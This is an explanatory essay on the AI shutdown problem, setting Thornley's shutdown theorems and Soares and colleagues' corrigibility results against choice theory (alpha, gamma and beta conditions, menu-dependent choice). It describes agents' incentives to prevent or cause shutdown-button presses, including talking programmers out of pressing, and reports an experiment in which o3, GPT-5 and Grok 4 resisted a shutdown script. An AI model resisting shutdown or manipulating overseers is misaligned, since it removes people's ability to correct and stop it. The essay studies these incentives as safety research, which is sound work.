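# Choice behaviour that no preference relation represents, and what the shutdown theorems say about it

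## The shutdown problem and agents described by their choices

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that does useful work and that people can still switch off. Most existing programs do not pose this problem. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, has no information that it can be turned off and no means of preventing it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. The problem arises when an agent pursues a goal, understands that it has an off-switch, and can interfere with the switch. For most goals, such an agent has a reason to interfere, because it would achieve less if it were switched off.

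In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) posed the shutdown problem as a small case of the broader problem of building agents that tolerate or help with their programmers' attempts to correct them, do not deceive the programmers, repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' control even while building new subsystems. They used the shutdown button as a model simple enough to prove things about, and did not expect engineers to put literal buttons on real agents.

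Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduced it to three requirements. The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Other writers have used this version. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the problem by the same three parts, and Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from them and then makes changes.

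Without the third requirement the problem would be trivial, since an agent that never does anything meets the first two. The reason for the ban on causing a press is less obvious. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent that wants its button pressed, and cannot reach the button itself, might do deliberate harm to get the programmers to press it. Thorstad drops this ban because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise end in catastrophe. He has a point about such cases, but the theorems treat preventing and causing a press symmetrically, so the problem as stated here includes both bans.

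### What a shutdown theorem claims

A shutdown theorem is a conditional. Conditions on an agent's preferences go in, and interference with the button comes out.

The earliest shutdown theorems concern expected utility maximisers, agents that behave as if they gave every outcome a score and took the action with the highest average score. In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has one scoring rule for its ordinary task, which applies if the button isn't pressed, and another that rewards shutting down, which applies if it is. The problem is how large to make that reward.

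Some invented numbers show why. Say the agent's default action earns 10 points if nobody presses, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent could instead spend a point's worth of effort talking the programmers out of it, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent. If the reward for shutting down after a press is c, the two actions are worth:

- default: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c
- talking them out of it: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c

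The second is larger whenever c is below 7.75. Another action, which also carries a one-point penalty but raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent, is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c. This beats the default whenever c is above 10.25. So the agent tries to prevent a press when the reward c is low and to cause one when it is high. Soares and colleagues prove both results for any action that carries a penalty and changes the chance of a press. Between the two thresholds the agent leaves the button alone, but the gap shrinks as the penalty for manipulation falls. With no penalty, the agent leaves the button alone only if c is exactly 10, the reward it gets when nobody presses. They concluded that a safe agent of this kind may have to be indifferent to whether anyone presses its button, and they knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

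Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents, which need not maximise expected utility. These agents have preferences over trajectories (full sequences of states and actions) and lotteries (probability distributions over trajectories, based on the agent's own beliefs). Roughly, the first theorem is that agents with a preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. The second is that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that agents patient enough to be useful will sometimes sacrifice something now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

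Thornley means the theorems as a guide for engineers. To be sure that an agent will not manipulate its shutdown button, engineers have to be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley looks for a condition that a useful agent could feasibly be trained to violate and whose violation would help keep the agent safe. On his first pass, he finds none that clearly meets both requirements. The theorems don't apply to an agent that violates a condition, but such an agent may still disable its button.

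How much the theorems show about real danger is disputed. Thorstad accepts Thornley's result but objects that it describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. An agent that is asked to shut down learns that the people asking probably see a risk. It may also care about respecting the request. Either could lead it to comply, even though it would otherwise have carried on.

Experiments on language models bear more on this dispute than on the theorems. Thorstad recounts a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to comply cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for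 Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown outranked everything else cut its rate to 2 per cent. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind then removed the resistance entirely in three leading models by telling them how to comply. These tests varied the instructions within one kind of situation, so they do not measure how an agent's choices in different situations fit together, which is what the theorems' conditions are about.

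### Menus, choice functions and preference relations

To ask how choices fit together, one needs a way to write them down that does not assume a preference behind them.

A menu, which Thornley calls an option set, is the set of options available in one choice. A choice function C gives, for each menu, the set of one or more options that the agent may choose from it. Alva and Doğan (2021) point out in *Choice and Market Design* that when this set has several members, the agent may be indifferent between them, or it may only have narrowed the options, leaving a later step to determine the outcome. The choice function does not specify which. It also covers menus that the agent never meets, so it describes what the agent would do as well as what it does.

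A preference relation compares options two at a time and makes no mention of menus. Thornley takes weak preference as basic, which one can read as "at least as good as", and defines three further relations from it:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
- It has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

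Indifference and gaps are both ways of lacking a strict preference, and they look the same in a choice between just X and Y. They differ in that a slight improvement to one option always breaks indifference but may not close a gap. Someone indifferent between two envelopes with three dollars in each will take whichever envelope gains a fourth dollar. Someone torn between two very different careers may stay torn after one employer adds a little to the salary.

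The link between the two descriptions is a rule. A preference relation represents a choice function if, in every menu, the agent may choose exactly the options to which no available option is strictly preferred. In symbols, with M for the menu and ≻ for strict preference:

C(M) = {X in M : there is no Y in M with Y ≻ X}

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this the non-dominance connection. It always gives the agent at least one option to choose from a finite menu, provided that the strict preferences contain no cycles.

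Thornley's example of an agent whose goal is to discover facts illustrates the rule. Its three options are a long run in which it discovers five facts (Long-5), a long run in which it discovers four (Long-4), and a short run, ended early by the button, in which it discovers three (Short). It strictly prefers Long-5 to Long-4. In the middle column below, it has a preferential gap between Short and each of the long runs. In the right-hand column, it is indifferent between Short and Long-4 and its preferences are transitive, so it must strictly prefer Long-5 to Short.

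| Menu | May choose, with gaps | May choose, with indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Long-5, Long-4 | Long-5 | Long-5 |
| Long-4, Short | Long-4 or Short | Long-4 or Short |
| Long-5, Short | Long-5 or Short | Long-5 |
| Long-5, Long-4, Short | Long-5 or Short | Long-5 |

The two columns match in the second row but differ in the third. This difference matters for the button because the agent with indifference will reliably take the longer run once that run is good enough, while the agent with gaps may still take the shorter one.

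Many textbooks use a different rule, which lets the agent choose any option that is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Alva and Doğan define rationalisation this way. But this rule breaks down when there are gaps. Faced with Long-5 and Short, the agent in the middle column finds neither at least as good as the other, so the rule would leave it nothing to choose. Since gaps are one of the main ideas for making agents safe to shut down, the non-dominance rule is better here. It allows for incomplete preferences and still specifies what the agent may choose.

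### A pattern that no preference relation fits

Even this permissive rule has limits. Suppose an agent chooses only x from the menu {x, y} and only y from {x, y, z}.

No preference relation represents these choices. The agent may not choose y from {x, y}, where x is the only other option, so it must strictly prefer x to y. But x is also in {x, y, z}, so that preference would rule out y there too, yet the agent chooses y. This argument does not assume that preferences are transitive or complete, so dropping those conditions does not help. Nor does using the textbook rule, under which an agent may choose any option that is at least as good as everything on the menu. If y is at least as good as everything in {x, y, z}, it is also at least as good as everything in {x, y}, so the agent should have been free to choose it there.

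Choices like these need not be foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea (x) rather than going home (y). On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine (z), and the guest goes home. The guest learned something about the evening ahead from the offer of cocaine. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued more generally that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values.

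Faced with a shutdown button, such an agent leaves it alone when its only other option is to try to prevent the pressing. When it can also try to cause the pressing, it chooses prevention. Whether it prefers leaving the button alone to preventing its pressing therefore depends on the menu. Thornley's theorems all exclude this kind of dependence by their first condition, Option Set Independence, which requires a preference that holds for one menu to hold for every menu. The condition lets him discuss preferences without mentioning menus. Thorstad lists it as Menu-Independence and notes that Sen challenged it, but does not dispute it himself. Thornley identifies one proposed design that would violate the condition, a utility function from Stuart Armstrong with a correcting term that keeps the agent indifferent to the pressing of its button. He thinks the approach shows some promise, although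 Soares and colleagues had already found several ways in which agents designed this way fail to be safe.

The theorems may still have implications for an agent with menu-dependent choices, although on a strict reading it falls outside them. Thornley assumes only that an agent can be modelled as if it had preferences, and he wants to predict which action the agent takes when it could tamper with the button. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels behaviourist, preferences are only a summary of choice patterns. If that is right, one could try to state the theorems' conditions directly for choices. Mentalists, who take preferences to be states of mind behind choices, would object that a summary of choices leaves out what matters, since the guest may like tea as much as before and simply know more about the host.

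Both sides can agree that the agent will do something when it has the chance to interfere with its shutdown button. Do the theorems apply to what it does, even though no preference relation represents its choices?

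## Choice functions that no preference relation represents

No preference relation represents an agent that chooses only x from {x, y} and only y from {x, y, z}, but one does represent the fact-finding agent with preferential gaps, whose choices also change with the menu. To tell these agents apart, we need conditions that compare choices from different menus. Choice theorists have studied many such conditions, and three of them, alpha, gamma and beta, are enough to answer most of the question of whether a preference relation represents an agent's choices.

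### Alpha, gamma and beta

A and B are menus with finitely many options. A ⊆ B means every option in A is also in B, and A ∪ B is the menu of all options in A or B. An option is choosable from a menu if the agent may choose it from that menu.

Alpha, or contraction consistency, concerns options disappearing:

if A ⊆ B, and x is in both A and C(B), then x is in C(A)

If a preference relation represents a choice function, any option that is choosable from a large menu stays choosable when other options are removed. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) gives an example that violates this condition. Someone picks apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse is also available. Brownies are therefore choosable from the three desserts but not from pie and brownies alone.

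Gamma, or expansion consistency, concerns menus being put together:

if x is in C(A) and in C(B), then x is in C(A ∪ B)

Suppose an agent has two rankings of its options and may choose any available option that comes top on either. From best to worst, the first ranking is y, x, z and the second is z, x, y. The agent may choose x from {x, y}, because the second ranking puts x above y, and from {x, z}, because the first puts x above z. But neither ranking puts x top among all three, so the agent may choose only y or z from {x, y, z}. These choices satisfy alpha but violate gamma.

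Alpha and gamma together require that an option in both A and B be choosable from A ∪ B if and only if it is choosable from A and from B. Alpha is the "only if" direction and gamma is the "if".

Property beta is about options that seem to be tied:

if x and y are both in C(A), and A ⊆ B, then C(B) contains both of them or neither

The fact-finding agent with gaps fails beta. Long-4 and Short are both choosable when they are the only options, but when Long-5 is added, Long-4 is no longer choosable, while Short still is.

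Some writers use a stronger version of beta, under which, if any option in A is choosable from B, everything choosable from A is choosable from B. Brandt and Dong (2022) note in *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* that the two versions are equivalent when alpha holds. Suppose x is in A and choosable from B, and y is choosable from A. By alpha, x is also choosable from A. Since x and y are both choosable from A and x is choosable from B, beta implies that y is choosable from B.

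### When a preference relation exists

If the choice function covers every finite menu, a preference relation represents it exactly when alpha and gamma both hold. Brandt and Harrenstein trace this result to a 1971 paper by Amartya Sen.

If a relation ≻ represents C, then C satisfies alpha and gamma. Alpha holds because an agent that strictly prefers nothing in B to x also strictly prefers nothing in any subset of B to x. Gamma holds because an agent that strictly prefers nothing in A to x and nothing in B to x strictly prefers nothing in A ∪ B to x.

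For the other direction, assume alpha and gamma, and define x ≻ y to mean that x is the only choosable option in {x, y}. Take any menu M and any option x in it.

- If x is in C(M), then by alpha x is choosable from {x, y} for every other y in M. So no y in M has y ≻ x.
- If no y in M has y ≻ x, then x is choosable from every pair {x, y}. These pairs together make up M, so applying gamma to them one after another puts x in C(M).

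So C(M) contains exactly the options that nothing in M beats, and ≻ represents C.

The proof also shows that choices from pairs fix the strict preferences of any relation that represents C, since the relation has to agree with those choices. If both options in a pair are choosable, the pair can count as indifference or as a preferential gap, and the non-dominance rule gives the same choices either way. Brandt and Dong state the theorem for complete relations, which have no gaps, but this only requires labelling every such pair as indifference.

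The theorem depends on the choice function covering every menu. If nobody ever offers the dessert eater just pie and brownies, the failure of alpha goes unobserved. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, quotes Hans Herzberger's warning about choice functions that meet a consistency condition only because critical menus are missing. A record of an agent's past behaviour nearly always has such gaps, so a record with no violations is weak evidence that alpha holds.

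Replacing gamma with beta gives something much stronger, a ranking that is complete and transitive. Read x as at least as good as y when x is choosable from {x, y}. This compares every pair, so the ranking is complete. For transitivity, suppose that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z. Something must be choosable from {x, y, z}:

- If it is x, there is nothing more to show.
- If it is y, then by alpha y is choosable from {x, y}, where x is choosable too, so by beta x is choosable from all three.
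- If it is z, the same argument with {y, z} brings in y, and y brings in x.

So x is choosable from {x, y, z} in every case, and by alpha it is choosable from {x, z}. Alpha and beta together also imply gamma, so this ranking represents the choices.

A preference relation can therefore still represent an agent with incomplete preferences that fails beta. Only a failure of alpha or gamma rules out every such relation. The fact-finding agent lacks a preference between Long-4 and Short on every menu, and it stops choosing Long-4 when Long-5 is available only because it prefers Long-5 to Long-4. Thornley's POST-agents, which have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, fail beta in this way without violating his Option Set Independence.

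Alpha and gamma do not guarantee that strict preference is transitive. An agent might strictly prefer x to y and y to z, yet be willing to choose either x or z when they are the only options. Tyson proves that adding one further condition guarantees transitivity. The condition is that if everything choosable from B lies in a smaller menu A, then everything choosable from A must also be choosable from B. The agent above violates this condition because only x is choosable from all three options, but z is also choosable from {x, z}. Even with the condition, strict preferences can have gaps.

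If an agent always has exactly one choosable option, two options are never choosable together, so beta holds trivially and alpha alone is enough for a complete ranking without ties. If no preference relation represents such an agent's choices, the agent violates alpha.

### Cycles in choices from pairs

Suppose the agent chooses only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z} and only z from {x, z}. A cyclic relation would represent these choices if the agent never had to choose from all three options. But it must choose something from {x, y, z}, and alpha fails whichever option it chooses. Alpha requires any option choosable from {x, y, z} to be choosable from each pair that contains it, but x is not choosable from {x, z}, y is not choosable from {x, y}, and z is not choosable from {y, z}. Tyson proves the same result for longer cycles.

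The converse is false. Alpha can fail when the choices from pairs are in perfect order, as in an example from Brandt and Dong:

| Menu | Choosable |
|---|---|
| x, y | x |
| y, z | y |
| x, z | x |
| x, y, z | x or y |

In choices from pairs, this agent ranks x above y and y above z. Only the menu of three shows that no preference relation represents its choices, because y is choosable there even though x is available. Testing an agent only on pairs, a natural way to elicit preferences, would miss this.

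Choices can satisfy alpha and still reflect poor judgement. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, study people who choose as if their choice had no effect on their state of mind. In their example, alcohol is worth 1, being drunk is worth minus 2, and staying sober without a drink is worth 0. The drinker treats his state as fixed, so alcohol looks better by 1 whether he is drunk or sober. He drinks and ends up at minus 1, when he could have had 0. Dalton and Ghosal show that people who choose this way always satisfy alpha, so their choices from pairs contain no cycles.

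### Procedures that fail alpha

The best-known failure of alpha comes from a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa and is retold in Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002). A customer chooses chicken when a restaurant offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. This violates alpha because steak is chosen from the three dishes but not from steak and chicken alone. The usual explanation is that a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a steak. If the customer would also choose chicken over frog's legs, gamma fails too, because chicken is chosen from both pairs that include it but not from all three dishes.

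When a menu carries information, whether alpha fails can depend on which menu the agent sees first. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, points this out for the guest who goes home once his host offers cocaine as well as tea. If the offer of cocaine came first, the guest would presumably turn down a later invitation to tea alone, and alpha would not fail. Likewise, once the diner has seen frog's legs on the menu, he knows about the kitchen, whether or not they are available tonight. A choice function does not record the order in which menus arrive, so a case of this type is a real failure of alpha only if the agent would choose the same way whichever menu it met first, as it would if it made each choice with no memory of the others.

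Manners produce the pattern without any learning. Kalai and colleagues cite Sen's guest at a college tea party, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. The guest takes the small slice when the only other slice is medium, but takes the medium one when there is also a large slice.

More generally, an agent could rank its options a, b, c from best to worst and always take the second best. It takes b from all three but c from {b, c}, so alpha fails. Gamma also fails, because c is choosable from {a, c} and from {b, c} but not from {a, b, c}. The agent takes the worse option from every pair, just as an agent with the reverse ranking would. Anyone relying on its choices from pairs would predict that it takes the worst of a hundred options, but it takes the second best. Two rankings can explain the diner's choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus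 without. Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining a second-best chooser's choices among N options requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up.

Another of their procedures looks more like something an engineer might build. Someone tries to be as moral as possible, but if the most moral option would cost him too much, he gives up on morality and takes whatever is best for himself. Put a task in place of morality and safety in place of self-interest, and the result is an agent that does what serves the task best unless that is too risky, in which case it does the safest thing available. Take a minimum safety score of 3 and these invented numbers:

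| Option | Value for the task | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 |
| b | 8 | 5 |
| c | 2 | 9 |

From {b, c} the agent takes b, which is best for the task and safe enough. When a is also available, it is the best for the task but falls below the safety minimum, so the agent switches to safety and takes c. So c is choosable from all three options but not from {b, c}, and alpha fails. Gamma fails too, because the agent takes b from {a, b} and from {b, c}, but not from all three. Both failures occur because an unacceptable option can trigger the switch. If the agent ruled out the unsafe options first and then took the best of the rest for the task, it would choose b in both cases. That rule follows a ranking that puts every safe option above every unsafe one.

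#### A threshold that moves

Satisficing is Herbert Simon's name for choosing an option that is good enough but not necessarily the best. If the threshold is fixed, and the agent may choose any option that scores above it but takes the best available when none does, then one ranking represents its choices, with all the good-enough options tied at the top.

Tyson lets the threshold depend on the menu. In his example, four options w, x, y and z score 0, 1, 2 and 3. When the menu is {y, z}, the threshold is 3 and the agent may choose only z. Adding w, the worst option, lowers the threshold to 2, so the agent may also choose y. With all four on the menu, the threshold is 1 and the agent may choose anything except w. Alpha fails because the agent may choose y from {w, y, z} but not from {y, z}.

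Tyson's explanation is that choosing gets harder as the menu grows, so the agent perceives fewer of its own preferences. When w is on the menu, the agent still prefers z to y but no longer notices that it does. He assumes that a preference the agent perceives on a large menu is one it also perceives on any smaller menu containing both options. This is why his model still satisfies gamma. It also distinguishes his satisficer from the diner, whose preference for chicken over steak reverses when the menu grows.

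#### Several evaluators

An agent that combines the verdicts of several internal evaluators can fail alpha even if every evaluator is perfectly consistent. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, give an example with seven voters, who can just as well be evaluators inside one agent. Two rank the options x, y, z. Two rank them z, x, y. Three rank them y, z, x. The agent uses the Borda rule, which with three options gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third:

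- x gets 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 6
- y gets 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 8
- z gets 2 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7

So the agent chooses y from {x, y, z}. When only x and y are available, the rule amounts to a majority vote, and x wins by 4 to 3. This is the pattern that no preference relation fits. Because y also beats z by 5 to 2 and z beats x by 5 to 2, the votes form a strict cycle, so alpha had to fail whatever the point totals were.

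Gamma holds in this example because no option wins both of its pairs, but it can fail in others. Suppose three of five evaluators rank the options x, y, z and the other two rank them y, z, x. Option x then wins each of its pairs by 3 to 2, but y beats x by 7 points to 6 when all three options are available.

The agent could avoid all this by scoring every option once, over the full list of things it might ever face, and using that ranking on every menu. Kretz and Puppe point out that the agent's choice between two options then depends on how its evaluators rank an option that isn't on the menu. With the seven evaluators, the fixed ranking puts y above x. If the three evaluators who rank the options y, z, x switched to y, x, z, the fixed ranking would put x above y, although nobody had changed their mind about x and y.

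### What representation is left

Even when no preference relation represents a choice function, alpha guarantees a single ranking whose highest-ranked available option is choosable on every menu. The ranking starts with any option that is choosable from the full list, followed by any option that is choosable from the remainder, and so on. The highest-ranked option on a menu was therefore choosable from a list that contains the whole menu, so by alpha it is choosable from the menu too. Kretz and Puppe present the existence of such a ranking as equivalent to alpha, but it can exist without alpha. In Brandt and Dong's table, alpha fails, yet the ranking x, y, z meets this condition on every menu.

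Tyson's model of perceived preferences fits any choice function that satisfies gamma but not alpha. The model uses a separate preference relation for each menu, and requires that a strict preference on a large menu also hold on every smaller menu containing both options. Without this requirement, the model would fit any choices.

Sen denies that failing any of these conditions is irrational in itself, and the table sorts choice functions only by what can represent them.

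| Conditions | Example | What represents the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha and beta hold | Satisficing with a fixed threshold | One complete, transitive ranking |
| Alpha and gamma hold, beta fails | The fact-finding agent with gaps | One preference relation, which may have gaps |
| Alpha holds, gamma fails | The agent with two rival rankings | No single relation, but one ranking whose top option is always choosable |
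| Gamma holds, alpha fails | Tyson's satisficer; the seven evaluators | A relation for each menu, with strict preferences that survive the removal of other options |
| Both fail | The diner, the second-best chooser, the agent that switches to safety | Several rankings, each used for some of the menus |

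## Where the shutdown theorems use a preference relation

Thornley's proofs often take a preference an agent has on one menu and apply it to another. This step may be invalid if no preference relation represents the agent's choices, so it matters where the proofs use it.

The proofs use a model that resembles the Markov decision processes of reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the action and the current state of the environment together determine the probability of each possible next state. The model has no reward function, because Thornley is describing an agent whose training is over.

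He makes two general assumptions about this agent. First, people can model it as if it had beliefs about where its actions lead and preferences over the resulting lotteries. It weakly prefers one action to another if and only if it weakly prefers the lottery it expects from the first to the one it expects from the second. Second, it reliably does not take an action if it strictly prefers another available action.

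This link is only half of the non-dominance rule. It rules out an action if the agent prefers another available one, but it does not imply that the agent may take any action that remains. This half is enough for the theorems, because if the agent prefers one of three actions to both of the others, the link rules out those two and the agent takes the first.

### Option Set Independence

Thornley states Option Set Independence for weak preference: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y on one menu, it does so on every menu. Thorstad's version makes explicit that these menus contain both X and Y. Thornley defines strict preference, indifference and preferential gaps in terms of weak preference, so they also have to stay the same from menu to menu.

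Without Option Set Independence, Thornley's other conditions on preferences would all need restating before anyone could check whether an agent meets them. His transitivity condition, for example, is that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. The condition doesn't mention menus, so if the agent's preferences change with the menu, it is ambiguous until someone specifies whether all three preferences must hold on the same menu or may come from three different ones.

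### The First Theorem

The First Theorem is about what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions:

- Leave: leave the button alone, in which case the probability of a press is g.
- Prevent: try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f.
- Cause: try to cause a press, which raises the probability to h.

The probabilities f, g and h are the agent's own, and 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise it keeps running and chooses again. The three actions differ only in the probability of a press, so the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse in such a state if it would reliably choose Prevent, and shutdown-seeking if it would reliably choose Cause.

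For each action, the agent predicts one lottery that it will get if there is a press and another that it will choose if there isn't. P-Leave and U-Leave are the pressed and unpressed lotteries that follow Leave, and the other two actions have their own pairs. The theorem has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence.
2. Backward Induction. The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each of its present actions gives.
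3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. The agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which actions it took in shutdown-influencing states.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind how the lottery divides probability between them.
5. Transitivity of weak preference.
6. Better Chances. For any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

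The third condition allows the agent to care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button. It only has to be indifferent to whether it tried to interfere, and Thorstad doubts that an agent that respects human wishes would be. The fourth, which Thorstad describes as a weakened independence axiom, requires, for example, that an agent indifferent between X and Y also be indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z. He also names critics of several of the principles involved: Binmore on backward induction, Buchak on independence and Temkin on transitivity.

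The theorem does not assume completeness, so it also covers agents with preferential gaps. Given the six conditions, an agent that prefers some unpressed lottery to the corresponding pressed lottery will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably choose Cause.

#### The proof

To make the proof easier to follow, let f be 0.1, g be 0.5 and h be 0.9. By Backward Induction, the agent takes its actions to give these lotteries:

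- Prevent: 0.1 P-Prevent + 0.9 U-Prevent
- Leave: 0.5 P-Leave + 0.5 U-Leave
- Cause: 0.9 P-Cause + 0.1 U-Cause

Lemma 1 is that the agent is indifferent among the three P lotteries, and also among the three U lotteries. By the definition of a shutdown-influencing state, P-Prevent and P-Leave give the same probabilities to trajectories that match in everything except the first action. Condition 3 makes the agent indifferent between matching trajectories, and condition 4 then makes it indifferent between the two lotteries. The same argument covers the other pairs.

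Condition 4 also makes the agent indifferent between the Prevent lottery and a hybrid, 0.1 P-Leave + 0.9 U-Leave. The hybrid is the lottery the agent would face if it left the button alone and the chance of a press were still only 10 per cent. None of the agent's three actions produces this lottery, but the proof requires it as an intermediate step.

Lemma 2 is that if the agent prefers U to P for one action, it does so for all three. Suppose it prefers U-Prevent to P-Prevent. It is indifferent between P-Prevent and P-Leave, so by Transitivity it prefers U-Prevent to P-Leave. It is also indifferent between U-Leave and U-Prevent, so by Transitivity it prefers U-Leave to P-Leave. Thornley proves the same for indifference and for gaps.

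Suppose the agent prefers U-Leave to P-Leave. The hybrid gives a 90 per cent chance of U-Leave and the Leave lottery only 50 per cent, so the agent prefers the hybrid by Better Chances. It is indifferent between the Prevent lottery and the hybrid, so it prefers Prevent to Leave by Transitivity. We can use a second hybrid, made from P-Cause and U-Cause, to show that it also prefers Prevent to Cause. Given the link between preference and behaviour, the agent will then choose neither Leave nor Cause. If the agent instead prefers P to U, the same reasoning with the preferences reversed leads to the conclusion that it will choose Cause.

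Better Chances has to give a strict preference here, because the link excludes only actions that the agent strictly disprefers. If the agent only weakly preferred Prevent to Leave, it could be indifferent between them, and then the link would not exclude Leave.

#### Where the menu changes

Thornley invokes Option Set Independence at the start of the proof and notes that he relies on it throughout. The steps rely on it in different ways.

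| Step | Other conditions used | What has to carry over between menus |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers some U to its P | None | A preference between two lotteries it never chooses between in this situation |
| Lemma 1 | Conditions 3 and 4 | Indifference between lotteries that follow different actions |
| Lemma 2 | Transitivity | Preferences that may each come from a different menu |
| The hybrid beats Leave | Better Chances | A preference between U-Leave and P-Leave, applied to mixtures of them |
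| Prevent beats Leave and Cause | Transitivity | Preferences involving hybrids, applied to a menu without them |

The first and last rows matter most. In the theorem's situation, the agent never chooses between U and P, because which one it gets depends on whether someone presses the button. Its preference for U therefore has to come from another menu, perhaps a hypothetical one where it chooses between running on and shutting down. If preferences could change with the menu, an agent might prefer to keep running when offered that choice and still not prefer Prevent to Leave when those are its options.

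In the last row, the agent prefers the hybrid to the Leave lottery and is indifferent between the hybrid and the Prevent lottery. Both comparisons belong to menus that contain the hybrid, but the agent's actual menu contains only the Leave, Prevent and Cause lotteries. Option Set Independence allows Thornley to apply the resulting preference for the Prevent lottery over the Leave lottery to this menu.

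If the agent has no preference between U and P, the theorem doesn't predict which action it will choose. Better Chances is a biconditional, so the agent also has no preference between Leave, Prevent and Cause, and none of the three is ruled out. It has no reason to interfere, but it might still do so if it picks at random.

### The Second Theorem

The Second Theorem is meant to show that useful agents will often have preferences between continuing to run and shutting down. If they rarely did, the First Theorem would matter little. The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. Suppose that an agent meets these conditions and lacks a preference between X and Y. Then, for any option Z, it prefers Z to X exactly when it prefers Z to Y, and it prefers X to Z exactly when it prefers Y to Z.

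In the proof, Completeness implies that an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y is indifferent between them. If the agent prefers a lottery X+ to X, Transitivity then implies that it also prefers X+ to Y. The other cases work in the same way.

Thornley applies this to the fact-finding agent, now with six possible short trajectories, in which it discovers zero to five facts, and six long ones with the same range. To be of much use, the agent has to prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose it also lacked a preference between one short trajectory and each of two long ones, say those with three and four facts. It prefers the long trajectory with four facts to the long one with three, so by the theorem it would also have to prefer the one with four to the short one, which contradicts the supposition.

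For any short trajectory, the agent can therefore lack a preference between it and at most one long trajectory. The 6 short and 6 long trajectories form 36 short-long pairs, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one trajectory to the other.

These preferences depend on what the agent values. If it cares only about the number of facts, it is indifferent in the six pairs where the numbers match. It prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs and the short one in 15, so it would sometimes have a reason to prevent a press and sometimes a reason to cause one. If it also values a long trajectory as much as one extra fact, it prefers the long trajectory in 21 pairs and the short one in 10, and is indifferent in 5.

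Thornley admits that the example is too precise. A useful agent only has to generally prefer more facts, without ranking every extra fact above the last. But many preferences between same-length trajectories will still lead to many preferences between different-length ones.

An agent with gaps avoids this result, since it can lack a preference in all 36 pairs. An agent whose preferences change with the menu could also lack a preference in all 36, without any gaps, provided that it meets the pairs one at a time. It could prefer the long trajectory with four facts to the one with three, yet be indifferent between each of these and a given short trajectory when those two are its only options. Its preferences on each of these menus are complete and, with only two options, cannot violate Transitivity. The contradiction appears only when all three preferences have to hold together, as Option Set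 Independence requires. If all three trajectories were on one menu and the agent's preferences there were complete and transitive, at least one of the two indifferences would have to become a preference.

### The Third Theorem

In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can interfere with the button without using any time or resources. In practice, interfering would take time and resources that the agent could use for its goal. Because of the Third Theorem, Thornley doubts that this would be enough to stop the agent.

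The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also assumes that a number, called a utility, measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. Another condition, Pareto Indifference, requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at each step and a press at the same time. One can then write a trajectory as a list. For the fact-finding agent, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that it discovers six facts, then two, and then shuts down because of a press at the third step.

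Thornley's example starts from a modest amount of patience. A useful agent should be willing to pass up 50 facts now if it can discover 101 at the next step. Suppose also that the agent sees no value in one more step without any discoveries. Then:

- it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩
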